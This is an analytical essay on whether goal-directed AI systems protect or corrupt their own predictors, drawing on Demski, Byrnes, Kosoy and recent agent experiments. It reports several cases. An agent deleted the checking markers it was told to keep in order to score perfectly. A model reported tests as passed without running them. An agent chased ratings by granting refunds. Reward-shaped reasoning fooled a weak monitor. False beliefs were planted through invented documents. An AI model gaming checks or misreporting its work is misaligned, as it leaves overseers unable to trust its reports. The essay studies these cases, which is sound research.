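Even if acetylcholine sets the learning rate, a person's goals may not control it. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed to another hypothesis, that acetylcholine signals that something unfamiliar or uncertain is about to happen. Byrnes found this consistent with his own view, since uncertain moments are good times to learn. But the signal of uncertainty could come from the predictor itself. If it did, the brain would be an example of a predictor that manages its own learning, and would be weaker evidence that goals can safely influence the predictor.

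Neuroscientists have good evidence that replay helps the brain store memories of places, but they are less sure which aspects of an experience it replays. *Competition between memories for reactivation as a mechanism for long-delay credit assignment*, a 2025 preprint, uses a simulated network of neurons to study how animals learn to avoid a taste when the bad outcome comes hours later. If an animal encounters a second taste in between, it partly blames that taste for the outcome and avoids the first one less. The preprint's hypothesis is that the outcome reactivates earlier memories, which then compete to be associated with it.

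If this is right, replay affects what an animal believes about causes as well as how quickly it learns. If the goal-seeking part could choose which memories to reactivate, it could shift the blame for a bad outcome onto something that matters little to its goals. The simulation does not test whether goals can influence replay in this way, and like the evidence on acetylcholine, it leaves open how much control the goal-seeking part has.

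### A predictor that can see the plans

As a safeguard, Demski suggests giving the predictor access to the goal-seeking part's plans, so that it can account for any attempt to mislead it.

Suppose the dam program's predictor gives a 60 per cent chance that the water is dangerously high. A working gauge reads "low" 10 per cent of the time when the water is high, and 90 per cent of the time when it is not. If the goal-seeking part fixes the gauge at "low" and the predictor doesn't know this, its probability for high water falls to

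(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14.

If the predictor knows about the plan, it can disregard the reading, and its probability stays at 0.6.

Demski says that, in theory, nobody who uses a logical inductor as a predictor can reliably fool it in this way, because it will learn about the plans and compensate, provided its hardware, including its input channels, remains uncorrupted. The safeguard therefore protects against misleading evidence, but not against an agent that writes directly to its predictor's memory or cuts off its evidence altogether. It would still be useful in the second stage, where designers could keep the memory out of reach and give the predictor a full record of the goal-seeking part's plans, while leaving that part free to choose what to investigate.

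### Updates that depend on goals

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the theory of learning agents, challenged the idea that beliefs and goals can be kept apart. In a comment on Demski's essay, she pointed out that under some learning rules, how an agent updates its beliefs depends on its utility function and, in some sense, even on its policy.

Vanessa Kosoy's rules are for agents that cannot describe their whole environment. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), she explained that an agent that thinks about itself cannot have a perfect model of itself, because trying to build one leads to a kind of infinite loop. Her theory, *infra-Bayesianism*, therefore uses hypotheses that leave some things unspecified. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) compares this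 to facing an adversary who picks the distribution.

The earlier bet on the two urns shows how goals affect the update. Let s be the share of black marbles in urn X, so that the share in urn Y is 1 − s. The bet is worth 4s − 1 if the coin selects X and 3 − 4s if it selects Y. If an agent learns that the urn is X and considers only what can still happen, its worst case is −1, so it declines.

An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of what it would have got if it had learned something else. When it learns that the urn is X, it still counts the case where the urn was Y and it took the bet there. Each case had a probability of 1/2, so taking the bet is worth

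1/2 × (4s − 1) + 1/2 × (3 − 4s) = 1,

whatever s is. The agent takes the bet, just as it would have before learning which urn it was. Like an updateless agent, it keeps to the plan that looked best in advance.

An agent that does not care about money won or lost on urn Y would decline the bet, because the second term disappears and the bet could be worth as little as −1/2. After learning that the urn is X, both agents have the same hypotheses and evidence, and they assign the same value to every outcome that is still possible. They still end up in different states because they value money on urn Y differently. Every update such an agent makes depends on its goals, so the agent does not separate cleanly into a part that pursues accuracy and a part that pursues utility.

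This answers Demski's worry about two agents better than it answers his worry about corruption. The utility function enters Kosoy's update through a fixed rule, and the agent cannot use that rule to believe whatever it likes. But if the agent's goal-seeking part could rewrite the hypotheses, or the record of what the agent would otherwise have got, the agent could mislead itself as easily as the dam program can by editing its forecast. An infra-Bayesian agent may therefore still need protection while it learns, but the protection would have to cover the whole update rule, including its use of the utility function.

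### Whether a system can be purely epistemic

Designers who wall off a predictor might hope that it has no goals and makes no decisions. Demski and Byrnes later disagreed about whether this is possible. They were discussing a proposal by Demski for systems in which trainers could correct every part, not only the predictions they can check.

Byrnes proposed calling a system purely epistemic if it learns only from whether things are true or false, not from whether they are good or bad. He thinks an AI's world model should learn this way. Such training resists changes by the designers as well as by the agent. Byrnes warned that designers who plant a false belief in the model, even for safety, will be working against its training, which may bypass the edit.

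Demski replied that Byrnes's definition describes how the system learns, but not what it learns. As with the program searches discussed earlier, a record of accurate predictions doesn't rule out hypotheses that behave like agents and use their predictions as actions. Byrnes proposed restricting the hypotheses by making the predictor something like a *Bayes net*, a network of variables linked by probabilities, which couldn't contain an agent. He thinks even a very capable AI could work this way, because the rest of the system would do the planning.

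Restricting the predictor does not prevent other people from using it to plan. Someone could ask the dam's predictor what the gate program will do tonight, assuming that the town will be dry and the reservoir full next spring. Anyone who carried out the answer would be following a plan the predictor supplied. Demski concludes that builders need to make even predictors answer such questions responsibly.

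Demski also offered a stricter definition, in which every part of the system is optimized only for accuracy, and only by changing beliefs to fit the world. Such a system would ignore the effects of its own predictions, so it would have no reason to make the world easier to predict. But he does not recommend building one, because its predictions could still affect the world even if it ignores those effects.

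Suppose everyone in the town reads the predictor's forecast of a water shortage. If it forecasts a shortage, people fill their baths and the reservoir runs low. If it forecasts plenty, they don't, and the water lasts. Let f(p) be the chance of a shortage when the forecast is p. An accurate forecast has to satisfy

p = f(p),

and here both 0 and 1 do. Each forecast would come true and have an error of zero, so accuracy gives the predictor no reason to choose one over the other, although the town is much better off with the first.

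Byrnes raised the same problem for an agent that acts on expectations about itself. Whether it expects to stand up or stay seated, it does what it expects, so either expectation is correct. He thinks the brain settles such cases with a separate system that judges expectations as good or bad, and he would call any mechanism that settles them a choice of utility function. Demski considers beliefs a kind of decision whenever the world can respond to them. They agree that designers should provide some way to choose among self-fulfilling predictions instead of leaving the result to chance. Demski would have the predictor alert its users when more than one forecast would come true if made, and leave the important choices to them.

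## What trained AI systems have done

Researchers have tested parts of the standard argument on trained AI systems, mostly ones built on *language models*, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and then get further training to give useful answers. A language model's knowledge of the world is in its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding a program that lets it use tools, and sometimes a file where it keeps notes on past tasks. Many such agents can rewrite their program or their notes but not their weights, so most experiments test only part of the predictor.

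To support the standard argument, an experiment has to show that a system keeps or improves its predictor because doing so serves the system's goals. Good predictions alone don't show this, because design or training can also produce them.

### A program that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a test instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs. It starts with a single coding agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, and has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its code. The system then runs the new version on a programming test and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. The system picks the next agent to modify from this archive, favouring agents with high scores and few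 descendants.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which tests coding in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The gains carried over to a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the best one 59.5 per cent.

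Some of the changes gave the agent better information, for example through a tool for viewing chosen lines of a file instead of the whole file. Others changed how it worked, for example by having it try a task several times and use a language model to pick the best attempt. The language model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so the agent could not have damaged most of its predictor.

The system chose which changes to build on by test score, not by the agent's own judgement. The agent proposed changes because its instructions told it to, and it could not edit the rules for selecting agents. Every agent in the archive could still edit code, but only because the system discarded those that could not. Agents did make harmful changes. In a comparison without the archive, each working version replaced the one before, and a single bad change made later improvements harder. The experiment therefore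 shows that self-modification can produce better agents when an outside test filters the results, but not that an agent would reject a harmful change on its own.

In another run, the test was imperfect. Zhang and colleagues set their system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out a tool's results without having used the tool when it had a very long text to work from. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any. To detect the fault, they had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model had invented a result.

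One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by improving its logs and removing invented results from its output. Another got a perfect 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers that the check looked for, which it had been told not to do. This resembles wireheading, since the agent got a perfect score while the model could still invent results.

It is less clear that the agent meant to cheat. It could not see the checking code, and a comment in its new code describes the edit as a switch to a more structured format. The edit raised the agent's score whatever the reason for it. Zhang and colleagues do report that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the checking code.

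Similar systems vary in how much of themselves they can change. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that also relies on a metric to guide its search. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Such systems could do themselves more damage, but their behaviour would be evidence about their incentives only if they decided for themselves which changes to keep.

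### Agents that spoil their own notes

An agent that keeps notes can acquire false beliefs without any change to its weights. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studies agents that keep rewriting their notes into general lessons. In one comparison, an agent with rewritten notes scored 43.2 per cent, while an agent with the raw records of earlier attempts scored 76.6 per cent. An agent that could add lessons but not rewrite old ones scored 50.0 per cent, so most of the loss came from turning records into lessons and only a small part from overwriting. The agents grouped unrelated cases and drew rules that were too general.

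A summary drawn only from the records is a garbling of them, so by Blackwell's theorem an ideal reasoner could never do better with the summary than with the records. Real agents can use only so much text at once, so a good summary may still help them, but a bad one can greatly harm their performance. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a "context collapse", in which a model that has to rewrite all its notes at every step suddenly shrinks them to a short summary and then performs much worse.

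But agents that never consolidate their notes can get worse too. *Hippo* (2026) reports on an agent that stored lessons from all its attempts, successful or not, without consolidating them. Its performance improved at first, then declined until it was worse than with no notes.

Notes can make an agent perform worse, even though it can always ignore them. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that the agent responds correctly to what it reads. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without notes but failed with them. A language model acting as judge traced 52 per cent of these failures to a note that the agent had followed. In 20 per cent of the cases the note itself was wrong. In others, the agent misused a sound note or used it where it did not apply.

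*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-modification that leads to harmful results. It mostly measures safety, not accuracy. After a coding agent distilled strategies from its past work, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. Agents that built their own tools created ones with security flaws, or used sound tools unsafely, in 65.5 per cent of test cases on average across eight language models.

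One of their experiments comes closer to showing a false belief. They simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had then adopted a rule linking refunds to high ratings. The rule may well be accurate, since customers do like refunds. If so, the agent's world model was fine, and the problem was that it pursued the rating instead of what the rating was meant to measure.

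Not every agent declines in this way. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) finds that when agents update their notes, their performance on tasks they had already mastered falls by an average of only 2.3 per cent, and that protecting notes with a good record cuts this to 0.7 per cent. In *AMemGym* (2026), agents that received feedback got better at managing their notes, and the notes became more accurate. Feedback on whether a memory is correct gives the agent something close to the error signal that a predictor learns from.

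The agents in these studies update their notes as part of a routine that people designed. When the notes get worse, the likely cause is poor judgement, not a preference for bad notes. Such agents seem to be in the second of Demski and Byrnes's stages, when an agent can corrupt its predictor but does not see why it should not. *Useful Memories* adds that small errors build up because each rewrite starts from the last one. In Tětek and colleagues' model, errors grow instead because the agent cares less about losses in the distant future.

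### Reasoning toward a rewarded answer

Training can also change how a system reasons without the system choosing the change. Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) look for *motivated reasoning* in chains of thought after *reinforcement learning*, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In motivated reasoning, the reasoner starts from a conclusion it favours, then overstates the points for it and understates the points against it.

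Researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, in five separate settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for always recommending the safe option, the risky option, the immediate payoff or the larger delayed payoff. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and training moved it towards the best response and away from the worst. The rewards depended on the answer and on correct formatting, not on the quality of the reasoning.

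Howe and Carroll then gave each trained model a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour. As training went on, the models followed the principles less and their reasoning became more strained. One model that favoured immediate payoffs dismissed a larger delayed one, reasoning that it might not need the payoff in a year. Another concluded that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so lead to change. The model trained to prefer safe options and the model trained to prefer risky ones each justified the choices its training had rewarded, so the merits of the options can't explain both results.

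To measure this, Howe and Carroll had a larger model rate the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them also rated a sample of 50 cases, matching the model's rating in 27 and coming within one point in 46. They also used an untrained copy of the small model as a monitor. In a growing number of cases, the monitor spotted a violation when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. The larger model made this mistake far less often, at most twice in about 60 cases.

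These results suggest how a network with no separate predictor can go wrong. In Demski's two-level design, the predictor learns only from its own errors. In Howe and Carroll's model, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, and the reward for the answer adjusts all of them. If the model writes that a delayed payoff is worth little and then picks the rewarded option, training makes both the claim and the choice more likely. The dam program's actor earned credit for changing the 60 to a 1 in much the same way.

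However, what a model writes may differ from what it predicts. Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from *unfaithful* reasoning, which does not reflect how the model reached its answer. If the strained arguments are faithful, training has distorted how the model judges its options, but if they are unfaithful, the model may still hold accurate beliefs that its arguments leave out. The model's internal activity could help show which is the case, and *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) looks for signs of motivated reasoning in that activity before and after a model writes its chain of thought.

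The experiment has other limits. It covers one small model, and Howe and Carroll ran each training setup once, so they report no error bars. Their main prompt asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which makes rationalization more likely. With a stricter prompt, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly. The tasks were also easy enough to answer without written reasoning. A task that the model can solve only by reasoning well might keep its reasoning more honest, because bad reasoning would lead to wrong answers and lower rewards.

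### Planted beliefs

According to the standard argument, a capable agent that finds a false belief in its world model will repair it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims in language models, one at a time, and tested how robust the resulting beliefs were. The claims ranged from plausible ones, such as a false report of a recent event, to ones that contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

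Researchers compared three ways of planting a claim in a model: a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation, a direct edit to the weights that store a particular fact, and *synthetic document finetuning*. The third method trains the model further on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents that treat the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

| Method | Does the model use the claim in related tasks? | Does the claim survive a challenge? |
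|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Usually | Often not |
| Direct edit | Rarely | No |
| Invented documents | Usually | Usually, unless it contradicts basic knowledge |

One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. After training on the invented documents, models applied such claims in tasks that did not mention them, such as writing code for a smart oven. The models mostly kept the claims when Slocum and colleagues told them they had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also kept them through four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, and sometimes tried to persuade that model the claims were true.

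Thinking for longer made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues gave a model trained for reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens (pieces of words) to examine its beliefs. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350 °F, but its answer was still 450 °F. The researchers suspect that current training gives models no incentive to question deeply held beliefs.

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model that had learned a false inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. The gravity claim conflicts with much more of what the model knows than the claim about cakes does, so the model has more to check it against.

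Slocum and colleagues also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. Standard probes classified most of the claims planted through documents as true. In a stricter test, probes trained to pick out the planted falsehoods found most of them but missed the most plausible ones. The model may still believe a planted claim that a probe detects, because the probe may be responding to some quirk of the invented documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

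Capable models' failure to repair their beliefs after a warning is weaker evidence against the standard argument than it first appears. The models could not edit their weights, so they could only reject claims during a conversation. They also lost nothing by being wrong about cakes. And 40,000 documents that agree with each other are strong evidence to a reader with no reason to distrust them, so a model that believes them is updating much as a good predictor would. The experiment corrupted the predictor's inputs, which is a different kind of damage from changing a 60 to a 1.

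The results show that wanting accurate beliefs does not guarantee having them, because an agent has to find an error before it can fix it, and it searches using the beliefs it already has. Greater capability may not solve this. Slocum and colleagues report some evidence that planting beliefs through documents works better on larger models, and that it still works on models that know about the technique.

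### AI systems that help to build their successors

AI systems now do much of the work of developing new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage in early 2025. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

The company also gives each new Claude model the same task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another test, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance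 and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent in a week. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

These figures come from the company itself, and they are evidence of ability, not motive. Suppose the engineers tell the dam program to rewrite its rainfall routine, and it does the job well. This shows that it can improve a predictor, but a program that only follows instructions would also have made the forecasts worse if told to. To learn the program's goals, the engineers would have to see what it does when nobody has told it which result to aim for.

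A model that improves its successor's predictor may leave its own unchanged, because the successor is a separate system. The improvement serves the model's goals only if the successor will pursue them too. In Anthropic's account, people still choose most of the goals and decide which results to trust, but Claude is getting better at suggesting what to do next. At 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20 per cent of the time. What such systems do when they can choose freely will matter more as people hand over more of these decisions.

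### How to test the incentive itself

The experiments are relevant to different premises of the standard argument. In none of them did a system use its own goals to decide whether to accept a change to its predictor.

| Experiment | What determined the change | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewriting agents (Zhang and colleagues) | A test score | Premise 2 (foresight), since agents made harmful edits, and premise 1 (goals about the world), since one edit raised the score without fixing the fault |
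| Agents that rewrite their notes | A fixed routine | Premise 2, and premise 4 (better prediction, better choices), since agents misused sound notes |
| The refund rule (Shao and colleagues) | Customer ratings | Premise 1 |
| Motivated reasoning (Howe and Carroll) | Rewards in training | Premise 1, and whether a network has a predictor separate from its goals |
| Planted beliefs (Slocum and colleagues) | The researchers | Premise 2, since an agent cannot count a loss that it does not notice |
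| Claude's work on AI development (Anthropic) | People's instructions | The ability to improve a predictor, which the conclusion takes for granted |

Premise 3, that the agent judges changes by its present goals, is missing from the table. To test it along with the others, researchers could offer a system a real change to its own predictor and let it accept or refuse. The system would need a task in which forecasts matter. It would also have to show that it understood the offer, for instance by predicting how well it would do the task after the change. Its instructions and rewards would have to favour neither accepting nor refusing.

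Some of the offers should make forecasts more accurate and others less accurate. Within each group, some should raise the system's score and others lower it. A system with goals about the world would accept offers that improve its accuracy even if they lower its score, while a system whose goal is a high score would accept offers that raise its score even if they make its forecasts less accurate.

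A language model might choose accuracy only because it has read that sensible agents do, so researchers should also vary how much accuracy is worth. For the dam program, a perfect forecast is worth 0.16 a night when the chance of a storm is 20 per cent, but only 0.01 when the chance is 95 per cent. A system that protects its predictor to serve its goals should give up far more for the forecast in the first case than in the second. If it would give up the same amount in both, it is probably following a habit from its training. Researchers could also offer the system changes to a predictor that an unrelated system uses. If it guards that predictor as carefully as its own, its goals are probably not the reason.
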